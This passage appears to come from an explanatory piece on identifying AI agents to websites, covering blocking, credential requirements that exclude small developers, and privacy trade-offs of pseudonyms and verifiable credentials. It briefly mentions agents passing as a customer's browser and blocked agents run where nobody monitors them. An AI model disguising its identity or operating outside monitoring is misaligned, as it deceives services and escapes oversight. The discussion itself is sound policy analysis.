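Naming an agent also makes it easier to block, as Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse. South's paper argues that websites which can't tell good agents from bad ones will increasingly block both. That is a persuasive reason for an agent to identify itself if websites already block it, but less so if it passes as a customer's browser. Shops could encourage agents to identify themselves by offering identified agents better access, such as a fast API instead of pages designed for people.

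Strict requirements may also shut out honest agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that hobbyists and small companies can't afford the identity systems of a large firm, so a service that rejects every agent without approved credentials screens for resources more than for trustworthiness. Employees whose useful agents are blocked may run them where nobody monitors them. The researchers see no fully satisfactory solution, because looser requirements would also let the dangerous agents back in.

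### Privacy

If one company confirms a person's identity every time her agents visit a new service, it learns which bank, clinic and dating site she uses. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their proposal. One remedy is to use a different pseudonym for each service, as with personhood credentials, but with these tokens the company that issues the pseudonyms still sees every visit.

Verifiable credentials are signed statements that an agent keeps and shows directly to a service, often without contacting the issuer. The agent can limit what it reveals to what the service needs, such as its permission to read a certain medical record. South and colleagues consider these credentials better for privacy but harder to introduce, because developers would have to rebuild functions such as renewal and cancellation that OAuth software already provides. Otsuka and colleagues add that even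 when a credential reveals nothing, the time and place of each check can show a good deal about what an organisation's agents are doing.

Investigators need to link an agent's actions to one another, but those links can expose a person's private life. For safeguards at a single service, a lasting pseudonym for the user is a fair compromise. An agent that works for only one person needs a pseudonym too, because a fixed name would identify that person at every service the agent used. A popular shopping agent can use the same name everywhere without revealing much about any customer.
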